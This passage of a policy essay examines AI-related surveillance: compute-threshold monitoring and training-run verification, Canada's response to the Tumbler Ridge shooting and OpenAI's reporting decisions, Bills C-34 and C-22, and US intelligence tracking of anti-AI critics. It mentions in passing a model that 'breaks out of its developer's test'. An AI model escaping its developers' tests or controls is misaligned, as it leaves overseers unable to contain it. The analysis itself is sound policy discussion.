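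*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called the figure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and noted that it includes the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows exceptions and that Anthropic's strongest models probably used more compute. He also estimated that training methods new in 2026 achieve the same result with about a third of the operations.

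Nesov's reply is reasonable for 2026 but not very reassuring about later years. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 operations today, and methods improve threefold every year. After four years it would need 10^26 ÷ 81, or about 1.2 × 10^24, which roughly 400 of the chips in the table could perform. A government that kept its threshold at 10^26 would miss the danger. One that lowered it to keep up would be supervising thousands of organisations, and after several more years would have to consider supervising individuals. This could happen without anyone misusing the system, because the original justification would itself require each extension.

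Progress at that rate is not certain, and better methods also let the largest companies build stronger models with the chips they have. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A fixed threshold might therefore still identify the leading developers even after some dangerous models fall below it.

Another option is to measure the models themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Calculating loss protects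 privacy in one respect, because it does not require a list of computing customers, but outsiders would need access to the developer.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises outside evaluators access to systems and data comparable to what its own risk teams have. The agreements with those evaluators should specify whether this access includes customers' conversations.

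### The dispute over nonproliferation and liberty

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, objected to this whole approach in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a printing press, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A government that tries to control development instead of harmful uses must therefore restrict who can have the technology. In his view, licensing and surveillance would concentrate AI in a few companies and agencies, and the rest of society would lose the means to defend itself against them.

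The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) against "nonproliferation", their term for policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands. As training gets cheaper, they say, enforcement has to become more intrusive to have the same effect. They also think nonproliferation makes society brittle, because everyone comes to depend on a few well-guarded systems whose failure would be disastrous. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the defences that an attacker would have to overcome, with or without AI. They support some monitoring, including incident reporting, which they think would help to settle disagreements about how large the risks are.

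Supporters of compute monitoring reply that inspecting a data centre is very different from watching a population. They argue that inspectors visit factories and nuclear plants, and that this is not generally considered mass surveillance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, acknowledges the risks of privacy loss and concentrated power, and recommends exempting small-scale computing.

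Supporters of these proposals reply that verification can be designed to reveal very little. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that data centre chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later have to show inspectors a training history that matched the fingerprints. A fingerprint does not disclose the model or its data, and laptops and phones would need no changes.

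Such a system needs only a small sample if the forbidden training run is large. If a secret run uses 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips, an inspector who checks 500 chips at random has about a 0.7 per cent chance (0.99^500) of missing every chip in the run. If the run needs only 10 chips, the inspector must check nearly 40,000 to be equally sure of finding one. Checks can therefore stay light only while forbidden runs need many chips, which is also the condition that keeps the threshold high.

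The supporters currently have the stronger argument. Reports from a few companies on training runs costing over $100 million threaten almost nobody's privacy, and Howard's comparison with the printing press is little help in assessing a model that breaks out of its developer's test. The identity checks for cloud customers are the exception, because they would have covered ordinary users from the start.

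The critics' argument about where the policy leads is more convincing. Control can also fail after training. Wasil and colleagues warn that the government may be able to do little once someone has stolen or leaked a powerful model, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. A government determined to stop every misuse would then have to monitor what people do with their own computers, as in Bostrom's example of glass and batteries.

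A legislature could reduce this danger by fixing the threshold in the original law, so that an agency could not lower it alone, and by forbidding the use of customer records for any other purpose. It could also decide in advance to respond to cheap, dangerous models by protecting their likely targets. Bostrom himself suggests beginning with partial measures of this kind, such as tracking key laboratory equipment and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. Those checks would also collect names, but from people buying the materials for a biological weapon, a far smaller group than computer users.

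## Canada: a mass shooting, chatbot records and lawful access

Proposals to monitor computing mostly concern the companies that build AI models, but a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 turned attention to the people who use them. Months earlier, OpenAI had reviewed the shooter's ChatGPT conversations and closed the account, but it had not told the police.

The public debate that followed conflated three separate matters: what AI companies choose to report, a bill on social media and chatbots (C-34), and a lawful access bill (C-22). Lawful access laws require communications companies to be able to give police and intelligence agencies data on demand, but do not normally require them to report anything unasked.

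### What OpenAI knew

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported that the messages described scenarios of gun violence. Staff read them and debated whether to tell the Canadian police, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to ministers from two media policy researchers at McGill University (Owen and Hayes, 2026). The company banned the account but did not tell the police.

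On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, shot and killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher's aide at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, only after the attack. After police named the shooter, the company found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

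The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the earlier ban about ten days later, and Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. Solomon and three other ministers met company representatives on 24 February and said afterwards that they were disappointed. The justice minister threatened legislation unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted a national minimum standard for reporting, saying companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" (Global News, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

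Eby also said that the attack could have been prevented, but nobody can establish that. Van Rootselaar had a history of mental health contacts with the police, according to Newsday, so officers knew of her and had not foreseen the attack. But that history makes the missing report more important, because the police could have read it alongside what they already knew.

In September an American magazine published what it said were the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, without disclosing its sources. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) reported that their publication drew attention to whether the chatbot had coached her. If it did, making the product safer is more urgent than reporting users to the police, which is at best a backup measure.

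### How the threshold changed

The Republic reported that OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to the police if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. A spokesperson defended a high threshold, citing the unintended consequences of overly broad referrals (CGTN, 2026). This concern is fair because a mistaken referral can bring armed officers to the home of someone who is writing a crime novel or going through a crisis.

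O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Solomon two days after the meeting. In June 2025 reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". The company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user who is planning violence may never mention the target, means or timing to a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria.

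O'Leary dated this change to "several months ago", and Global News could not get a more exact date. If the company loosened its rule before the shooting, as the phrase suggests, the account would have met the new standard, but the company apparently did not apply it to users it had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon tried to close that gap in March by asking Altman to re-examine every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP.

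The request was understandable, but no law set a standard for it. Canadian privacy law allows companies to disclose information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require them to. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of how sensitive its automated systems should be. Each promise may be sensible, but together they expand the monitoring of private conversations through a company's internal rules, under pressure from ministers and without a vote in Parliament.

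### How many innocent users a detector would flag

Software that looks for violent users faces the same problem as Total Information Awareness: real targets are so rare that most alarms are false. Suppose that ten million people use a chatbot and that 100 of them are planning serious violence. The detector flags 90 of the 100, and it correctly clears 99 per cent of everyone else, a rate that statisticians call its specificity. The number of innocent people it flags is:

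9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999

The company therefore gets about 100,000 false alarms and 90 correct ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,100 is right. Better software helps a great deal, but it has to be extraordinarily good before even half of the alarms are correct:

| Specificity | Innocent users flagged | Planners flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99,999 | 90 | 0.09% |
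| 99.9% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 99.999% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

These inputs are invented, and O'Leary's letter contained no error rates to use instead. The result does not depend much on the guessed number of planners. With 1,000 planners instead of 100, and 99 per cent specificity, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

Human review makes referrals more accurate. If reviewers clear 99 per cent of the innocent people in the top row and keep 90 per cent of the planners, the company refers about 1,000 innocent people and 81 planners to the police. To do this, its staff must read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people. At ten minutes per person, this takes about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for nine employees. A large AI company could easily afford this, so cost will not limit the practice.

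The calculation is a strong argument against sending automated alerts straight to the police, but a much weaker one against requiring a report once trained people have read a conversation and found it alarming. At Tumbler Ridge, the software flagged the right account and staff took it seriously enough to argue about it, but the decision that followed was wrong.

### What Bill C-34 requires of chatbots

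The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It succeeded an earlier online harms bill, C-63, and covers chatbots, as Owen and Hayes had urged two weeks after the shooting. The government says the bill would make online services answerable for the risks they create (Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*).

Despite calls for a legal duty to report dangerous users, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), as introduced, does not clearly create one. It requires a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's old one because suspicion is enough and the danger need not be imminent.

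Other provisions are binding. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves, the chatbot must break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a person. Each company must also tell the Commission its criteria, if any, for notifying the police, how many notifications it made and to which agencies. It must publish most of this, without personal information.

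The bill states that nothing in it requires companies to search proactively for harmful content, but a chatbot cannot interrupt a user who announces an attack unless software checks every message for such announcements. The bill also exempts private messages on social media but not conversations with chatbots. A teenager's violent fantasy would therefore be exempt if sent privately to a friend but covered if typed to a chatbot. There is some justification for this difference, because the company's own product replies to the teenager and may encourage the idea. Still, many users treat chatbot conversations as private, and some will tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend.

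Much also depends on rules that nobody has written yet. The bill allows regulations on how companies must respond when users express violent intentions, but does not specify whether these could require companies to report users to the police. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a prominent critic of both bills, told a House of Commons committee on 1 December that he had counted 50 key decisions that C-34 leaves for later, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to a Commission that does not yet exist. In the same testimony, published as *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), he praised the bill's duty on platforms to act responsibly. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded an AI safety group, likewise called the bill an important first step whose effect depends on the details (The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026)).

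An article in the *Epoch Times* objects to the chatbot rules on civil liberties grounds, warning that chatbot companies would become intermediaries between users and the police, with unclear obligations and penalties of up to 3 per cent of their global revenue. A company would then have good reason to report too much, because it could lose billions by missing an attacker and very little by making a mistaken referral. The penalties enforce the bill's duties, so this pressure would be weaker while reporting remained a guideline and would become serious if regulations made it a duty.

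### Age checks and Tumbler Ridge

C-34 would also bar people under 16 from having accounts on certain social media services, unless the Commission exempts a service with adequate safeguards. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, mentioned Tumbler Ridge when defending the bill before the committee on 1 December (MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026)). The attack is relevant to the chatbot rules, but it does not support the age limit, which does not cover chatbots and would not have applied to an 18-year-old.

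The age limit is also the part of the bill that would affect the most people. Geist told the committee that tens of millions of Canadians might have to prove their age with documents or face scans. MediaPolicy.ca, a blog on Canadian media policy, expects platforms to clear most adults by checking their search and posting histories, and to ask for identification or a face scan only from people who seem close to 16. That would be more convenient, but companies would still analyse what adults have read and written before letting them keep their accounts. The bill would require companies to destroy the personal information they collect for age checks and bar them from using it for anything else. Geist replies that nothing requires the planned privacy review to happen before the ban begins.

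As of 5 December, the committee had one day of public testimony left. It will consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so Miller will largely decide which ones pass.

### A narrow duty to report

Parliament could take a middle course between trusting each company's judgment and requiring reports on anyone who seems suspicious. The law would require a company to notify the police only after a trained reviewer had read the conversation and found a credible threat of death or serious injury. The company would send only the relevant messages and the information needed to find the person, and the police could not use the material to investigate minor offences. Every company would then have the same threshold, as Eby wanted, and the police would not visit anyone because of an automated alert alone.

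The hardest choice is whether to limit the duty to imminent attacks. That limit could have allowed OpenAI to make the same decision in June 2025, because its reviewers saw no imminent planning, but without it the duty would cover more people who are angry, ill or writing fiction. It seems better to cover credible threats even when they have no stated date, as long as Parliament punishes companies for ignoring the duty and not for an honest misjudgment in a single case.

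Published statistics would show whether the standard was working. C-34's count of notifications would be a good start, but a company cannot know how many were justified. The RCMP could publish how many led to a charge, how many to medical or other help, and how many to nothing. The official evaluation of France's Olympic cameras used this kind of count to find that most alerts for abandoned objects were false.

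Privacy advocates could still object that people in distress will stop confiding in a chatbot if they know that staff may call the police, and would then never see the crisis services that C-34 requires. That harm is real and hard to measure, and is a reason to keep the duty narrow and explain it plainly to users. Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that the digital rights group OpenMedia asked the committee to make the Commission more independent and to build rights protections into companies' safety plans. Both changes would help, because the Commission's guidelines would otherwise determine how much private conversation reaches the police.

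### A lawful access bill with older roots

Bill C-22 reached the House of Commons on 12 March 2026, a month after the shooting (Parliament of Canada's *C-22*). Much of it predates the shooting, although the timing makes it look like a response. The government had already included lawful access powers in C-2, a border security bill, in June 2025, the month OpenAI banned the account. According to a comparison by the law firm Fasken (2026), both bills would let the government require "core providers", a designated group of communications companies, to develop technical capabilities for giving access to data, to install equipment and to notify the minister of certain matters.

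C-22 would also let the government order core providers to keep metadata for up to a year, a power that C-2 did not contain. The House later reduced the maximum to six months, according to The Dispute Index's *Canada Bill C-22* (2026). This part of the bill appeared only after the shooting, so not all of C-22 predates it. But the retention power excludes the content of communications, web browsing histories and social media activity (Geist (2026)), so it could not have preserved what Van Rootselaar typed.

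C-22 also does not require chatbot companies to report users. It is meant to ensure that companies can comply when the police or the intelligence service already have legal authority to obtain information. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police did not know that the chatbot conversations existed, so they had no reason to ask for them.

### The argument over C-22

The best argument for the bill is that a court order is useless if a company cannot carry it out. One supporter told the House that investigations had stalled, and some had gone cold, because providers had never built the systems to respond (openparliament.ca). Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, Canada's closest intelligence partners, already have such laws. *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part I*, a commentary by Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt on a Canadian law blog, also argues that Canada needs a lawful access regime, but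 acknowledges continuing objections about privacy, encryption and overbreadth.

Metadata retention is harder to defend. Public Safety officials told senators in November that the signals between phones and cell towers can show where a phone has been, and that companies do not always collect or keep them today. Police often learn of a crime weeks later, when such records may be gone. But ensuring that the records exist would require companies to store the movements of millions of people who are not suspected of anything. The records would stay with the companies, which is an important difference from the NSA's phone records programme. But when the United States ended that programme in 2015, it did not order phone companies to record more.

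In *Three Fixes for Lawful Access* (2026), Geist recommended that the Senate committee drop mandatory retention or cap it at 30 days, state that no order may require a company to weaken encryption, and narrow a new court order for subscriber information. That order would use the lowest threshold in Canadian criminal law and could reach any person or organisation that serves the public. Officials from the Justice department agreed that even a daycare might have to comply.

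On encryption, the government replies that C-22 requires no backdoors and that companies may refuse any requirement that would create a "systemic vulnerability" (*Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026)). Geist points out that the definition excludes risks affecting only people under a warrant. A minister could therefore argue that a tool built for one suspect is not systemic, although cryptographers doubt that anyone can confine such a tool to its intended targets. A researcher at the Citizen Lab, which studies digital surveillance at the University of Toronto, raised AI risk as a reason against the surveillance power, saying that AI-driven cyber threats had changed significantly since June and that communications systems should not be left with weaknesses.

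### The votes in Parliament

The House passed C-22 in June after the government cut off debate (Global News, *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes*). The Senate's national security committee held hearings in November. Several police groups urged senators to pass the bill without further changes, and rejected both a shorter retention period and a requirement that measures be "necessary and proportionate" (Geist 2026, *No Compromise*).

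The committee nevertheless added that requirement by 10 votes to 2. It also tightened the definition of systemic vulnerability and required an annual report on the use of subscriber information orders. But senators sided with the government on retention, voting 8 to 5 against limiting it to data that companies already collect, after an official said the change would undermine one of the bill's key goals (Geist (2026), in *The Bill C-22 Surveillance Map*). The next day the amendment's sponsor said colleagues had told him they had not fully understood it in the rush, but an attempt to reopen the question failed on a 6 to 6 tie. Senators described retention as essential to the bill, although C-2 had not included it (Geist (2026), in *Doubling Down on Metadata*).

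The full Senate passed C-22 on 3 December by 58 votes to 6, after voting 49 to 13 against a final amendment to protect encryption. Senator Tony Dean argued both that the amendment would erode a framework police had sought for more than two decades and that it was unnecessary because the bill did not affect end-to-end encryption. When a colleague asked how both could be true, Dean answered, "I obviously believe it can" (quoted in Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*).

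Another senator noted that the decryption clause follows the American wiretap law of 1994 and asked why Canada should demand less of Apple, Google or Signal. Geist replied that the American law excludes messaging services, which C-22 would cover. Signal has told committees of both chambers that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

C-22 now returns to the House, which must decide whether to accept the Senate's amendments. The government supported eight of the committee's eleven amendments but opposed the requirement that measures be necessary and proportionate. That requirement is fairly modest, because the cabinet and the minister are the ones who must be satisfied that each obligation meets the test. If the government removes it, ministers could impose obligations on communications companies without first concluding that they are needed.

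## The United States: opponents of AI as a security threat

American police and intelligence agencies have begun to watch for violence by people who oppose AI. In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and fusion centres, offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried*, which summarises WIRED's findings, describes a growing number of reports linking hostility to AI with possible domestic terrorism. Officials added anti-AI violence to the threats they already monitored, without Congress passing a law to permit it.

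### A label that covers murders and town halls

The new category is "anti-tech violent extremism", a term WIRED did not find in any public FBI or DHS report on domestic extremism. Analysts at New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau used it in a forecast that AI could cause enough disruption within five years to set off mass protests, which might turn into "civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". They also highlighted the case of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of a group with extreme views about AI and links to several killings. The victims included a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, so the case is weak evidence of a danger to the AI industry.

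Several fusion centres were monitoring town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres planned near their homes. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* quotes analysts in western Pennsylvania who named foreign states, criminals and environmental extremists as possible attackers of data centres. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* reports a warning from a regional centre in Virginia that anti-government extremists influenced by conspiracy theories might scout technology sites.

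Specialists outside government use a similar term, as in the headline of the Program on Extremism's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026). The label is reasonable as long as "violent" keeps its ordinary meaning, but files on violent extremism should not include complaints made at budget meetings.

Some headlines overstated what the documents show. For example, da Costa's *Why the FBI Now Sees “AI Criticism” as Domestic Terrorism* attributes to the bureau a view that the quoted passages do not contain. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes. The documents support the narrower complaint that analysts collected lawful criticism and treated it as a possible early sign of violence.

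### The Philadelphia bulletin

The best-documented example is a 4 December 2025 bulletin from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia police department. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) made it public. Analysts wrote that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres in the region, which had about 16 data centres and three more proposed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media* (2026), the analysts had "medium confidence" in the threat and acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans" to attack any local site. The Inquirer could not independently verify the document.

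Some of the posts the analysts collected were alarming. Users of an online image board discussed attacking data centres with explosives, and commenters on a local Facebook post named a proposed Amazon site as a possible target. Others were closer to jokes. One blog called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, above a drawing of an old computer stuck with arrows.

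The analysts then listed signs that the threat was increasing in the short term. These were "more disruptive First Amendment activity" (the amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly), online calls to boycott or protest against data centres, "extensive criticism of higher utility bills", and small acts of vandalism, the only item on the list that is a crime.

The Intercept's headline is fairly close to the bulletin's text, since the analysts searched social media for criticism of AI and named protected activity as an indicator. Nothing reported from the bulletin shows that police opened files on individual critics.

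### The violence on record

The most serious attack came four months later. Authorities say Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old who had written about humanity's "impending extinction", travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Early on 10 April 2026 he allegedly threw a petrol bomb that set fire to a gate at Altman's home, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged*, 2026).

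Nobody was hurt. Local News Matters reported that officers found a document titled "Your Last Warning", which allegedly advocated killing AI executives and listed names and apparent addresses. San Francisco prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026), and federal prosecutors brought explosives and firearms charges. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)).

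In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 shots through the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councilman who supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Klippenstein's *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics* describes an April intelligence note from the US Capitol Police that covers the shooting, the attack on Altman's home, and a man arrested in 2021 for plotting to blow up a data centre in Virginia. The Capitol Police acknowledged that they were not investigating any threats to members of Congress motivated by data centres. They quoted two menacing social media posts, judged that neither was an actionable threat, and sent the intelligence note to police and fusion centres around the country.

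These incidents are a good reason to warn people at risk. A list of executives' addresses endangers everyone on it, and police who found one and told nobody would be negligent. Agencies also set up fusion centres because they had failed to share what they knew before the September 2001 attacks. Eric Gripp, a Philadelphia police spokesperson, said the centre's assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not treat lawful speech as criminal.

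The Philadelphia analysts were also right that anger about AI could turn violent. But neither of the 2026 attacks was on a data centre, and no public information suggests that social media monitoring gave warning of either. A bulletin could have described the attacks and advised officials on home security without any information about boycotts or electricity bills.

### Lawful behaviour as a warning sign

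The Virginia analysts listed photography, observing security arrangements and attending demonstrations as potentially suspicious. They probably took photography and observation from the national guidelines for suspicious activity reports, which have included both as standard categories since the late 2000s because attackers sometimes study a target first. Under those guidelines, police should not report such behaviour unless specific facts suggest a connection to terrorism. An officer who sees only the list may report a resident for photographing a building site.

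Opposition to data centres is even less useful as a sign of danger because it is so common. A Gallup poll in 2026 found that seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centres in their area. Suppose that five people in a city of one million are planning an attack, and that all five oppose data centres:

- Among all residents, 5 in 1,000,000 are dangerous, or one in 200,000.
- Among opponents, 5 in about 700,000 are dangerous, or one in 140,000.

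The police therefore learn almost nothing from knowing that someone opposes data centres. But if ten residents discuss how to attack a particular site and one of them means it, the police have good reason to investigate all ten.

Complaints about bills do not predict much about an area, even if analysts use them to judge its mood rather than to pick out suspects. People complain almost wherever a company proposes a data centre, and attacks are extremely rare.

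Fusion centres have made this mistake before. In 2009 analysts in Virginia called the state's universities "nodes for radicalization", according to the ACLU of Virginia. Other centres warned police about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2012 a bipartisan Senate investigation examined 13 months of fusion centre reports to DHS and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt a plot. The centres may have improved since then, but the finding is a reason to ask what the newer reports have achieved.

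### Why no new statute was needed

Police do not need a warrant to read public posts or attend an open meeting, and the FBI can do considerably more. As Bunk recounts, attorneys general John Ashcroft and Michael Mukasey rewrote the bureau's guidelines after 2001 so that agents could try to find terrorists before they struck. Since 2008 the guidelines have allowed agents to open an "assessment" without any evidence that a person has committed or is planning a crime. An agent needs only an authorised purpose, such as preventing terrorism, and can then search government records, interview people, follow someone in public and use informants. *AI Makes Surveillance Simple* (2026), by Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, argues that AI makes such inquiries much easier to conduct.

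The main limit on the FBI is that it may not open an investigation "solely" because of speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. Defending Rights & Dissent's *Can the FBI Spy on the First Amendment?* (2026) describes this limit as weak in practice. An agent can satisfy the rule by pointing to a possible crime as well as the person's opinions, and an assessment requires very little evidence of the crime. The rule still prevents an agent from openly citing a person's views as the only reason for an inquiry.

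Local police act under state law, but a federal regulation restricts the intelligence databases that many of them share. Police may not store information about someone's political views in these databases unless it directly relates to a crime they reasonably suspect that person of committing. A bulletin about "extremists" in general, with no names, largely avoids this restriction.

Courts seldom intervene at this stage. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Army surveillance of lawful protest because the plaintiffs could show only that it discouraged them from speaking, which the Court held was not a specific enough injury. People who never learn that they appear in a report have even less chance to sue.

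A new category of extremism can therefore widen surveillance much as a new statute would. Once officials classify hostility to technology as extremism, they can apply every existing power over extremism to it. This is close to the routine expansion the Paris School describes. Because it requires no new legislation, people who oppose the wider surveillance have no bill to amend or defeat.

### What NSPM-7 changed

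President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7) on 25 September 2025, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The text, published as Federal Register's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), cites real violence, including two attempts on Trump's own life and a shooting at an immigration facility in Dallas. It attributes such violence to organised campaigns and names "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among their common threads. (NSPM-11, on the use of AI by national security agencies, is a separate document.)

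In a memorandum, Trump ordered the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which local police work under the FBI, to investigate people who recruit or radicalise others for political violence, and those who fund them. He told the attorney general to list motivations and other "indicia" shared by the groups responsible. He also promised local police grants for detecting domestic terrorism, which gives them a financial reason to describe local problems as domestic terrorism.

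The memorandum creates no new surveillance power and requires agencies to follow existing law. The ACLU of Maine points out that a president cannot override the First Amendment by memorandum. But the memorandum changes which investigations agents pursue first. *How a little-known Trump directive reshaped the government's counterterrorism approach* (Haas, 2026) describes it as the framework for a series of investigations and prosecutions. Hina Shamsi of the ACLU told the *Guardian* that the "vague and over-broad language" in an FBI document on opponents of immigration enforcement was what the organisation had feared from NSPM-7 (Common Dreams).

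NSPM-7's influence on the reports about AI is less certain. The memorandum never mentions AI or data centres. The Philadelphia bulletin appeared ten weeks later and drew on an "anti-capitalist blog", which fits one of the threads the memorandum lists, but the bulletin's stated sources are news articles, a journal article and DHS reports. Attorney General Pam Bondi's instructions for carrying out NSPM-7 have the same date as the bulletin, so they are unlikely to have prompted it. Fusion centres had also been writing about protesters for years, so NSPM-7 probably made this work a higher priority but did not start it.

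The greater danger is that a report could lead to a financial investigation. If federal agents accepted that a campaign against data centres was connected to extremism, NSPM-7 would encourage them to examine the campaign's donors, bank records and tax-exempt status. No published case shows them doing this to a group that opposes AI.

### Companies that watch their critics

Private firms were selling similar warnings before Trump signed NSPM-7. In March 2025, RANE Network, a corporate intelligence company, offered federal energy regulators a report on "anti-technology sector sentiment", according to the offer, which Boguslaw (2026) obtained. In 2026, another firm, Liferaft, analysed thousands of posts about AI executives and data centres.

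AI companies also monitor threats themselves. Anthropic tracks protests near its executives and offices, keeps records on "persons of interest" and reports some people to the police, according to Boguslaw. In one case it reported a man who had told its chatbot Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". The man later said he had been joking. Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing its policy.

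Boguslaw calls this "pre-crime" policing. That seems unfair in the rifle case, since the man had described a weapon and a target. OpenAI's silence before the Tumbler Ridge shooting also shows the risk of waiting. His criticism of protest tracking is stronger. A company can reasonably steer an executive away from a demonstration, but it has no good reason to give the police information about people who merely attend one.

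The exchange of information could soon become more formal. A report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urges the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, a status that already covers dams and hospitals. It argues that a flaw in one widely used model could spread to many systems built on it, and that the government needs a lead agency to coordinate protection. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the designation would serve largely to increase surveillance of AI's critics.

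ARI cites attacks on models and supply chains as its reasons, and the headline attributes a motive to the whole industry that is not in the proposal. Still, the designation would give companies and federal agencies more opportunities to share reports about people. The government could reduce that risk by limiting sharing to technical weaknesses and credible threats, and excluding lawful protest.

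### Challenges to the memorandum

Opposition to NSPM-7 has come from the right as well as the left. In August 2026 the libertarian Cato Institute and the free speech group FIRE joined a court brief arguing that the memorandum treats left-leaning views as signs of terrorism. According to Protect Democracy's *New amicus brief criticizes NSPM-7-authorized surveillance* (2026), the brief accuses DHS of infiltrating meetings, watching encrypted chats and secretly taking several years of financial records from unions and nonprofits. The alleged surveillance is far more intrusive than reading public posts.

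In Congress, Representatives Jim McGovern and Delia Ramirez are leading an inquiry into NSPM-7, and the campaign group Demand Progress wants Congress to end the memorandum. The Senate postponed a hearing for which a witness had prepared testimony on the dangers of the domestic terrorist label (Just Security's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7)*). Ending NSPM-7 would remove the instruction to pursue certain political movements, but it would leave the FBI's 2008 guidelines and the fusion centres in place, so analysts could still write about "anti-tech" extremists under the earlier rules.

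## Planned expansion or seized opportunity

American analysts began writing about "anti-tech" extremists without a new law and, as far as the leaked documents show, without a plan to widen surveillance. By contrast, officials had wanted many of the Patriot Act's powers for years before the attacks that persuaded Congress to grant them. Critics tend to describe both as governments exploiting fear. Separating four explanations helps in judging whether that is fair. Each needs different evidence, and more than one can be true of the same power at different times.

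### Four explanations and their evidence

Officials may knowingly misstate a threat. To show that they did, a critic needs evidence that they knew the claim was false when they made it, such as an internal report that contradicted it. Showing that the claim later turned out to be wrong is not enough.

Officials may instead have a proposal ready and wait for an event that makes it acceptable. Drafts that predate the event support this explanation, and private remarks about timing support it more strongly. Neither shows that the officials thought the threat was not real, since people who push the same proposal for many years usually believe in it.

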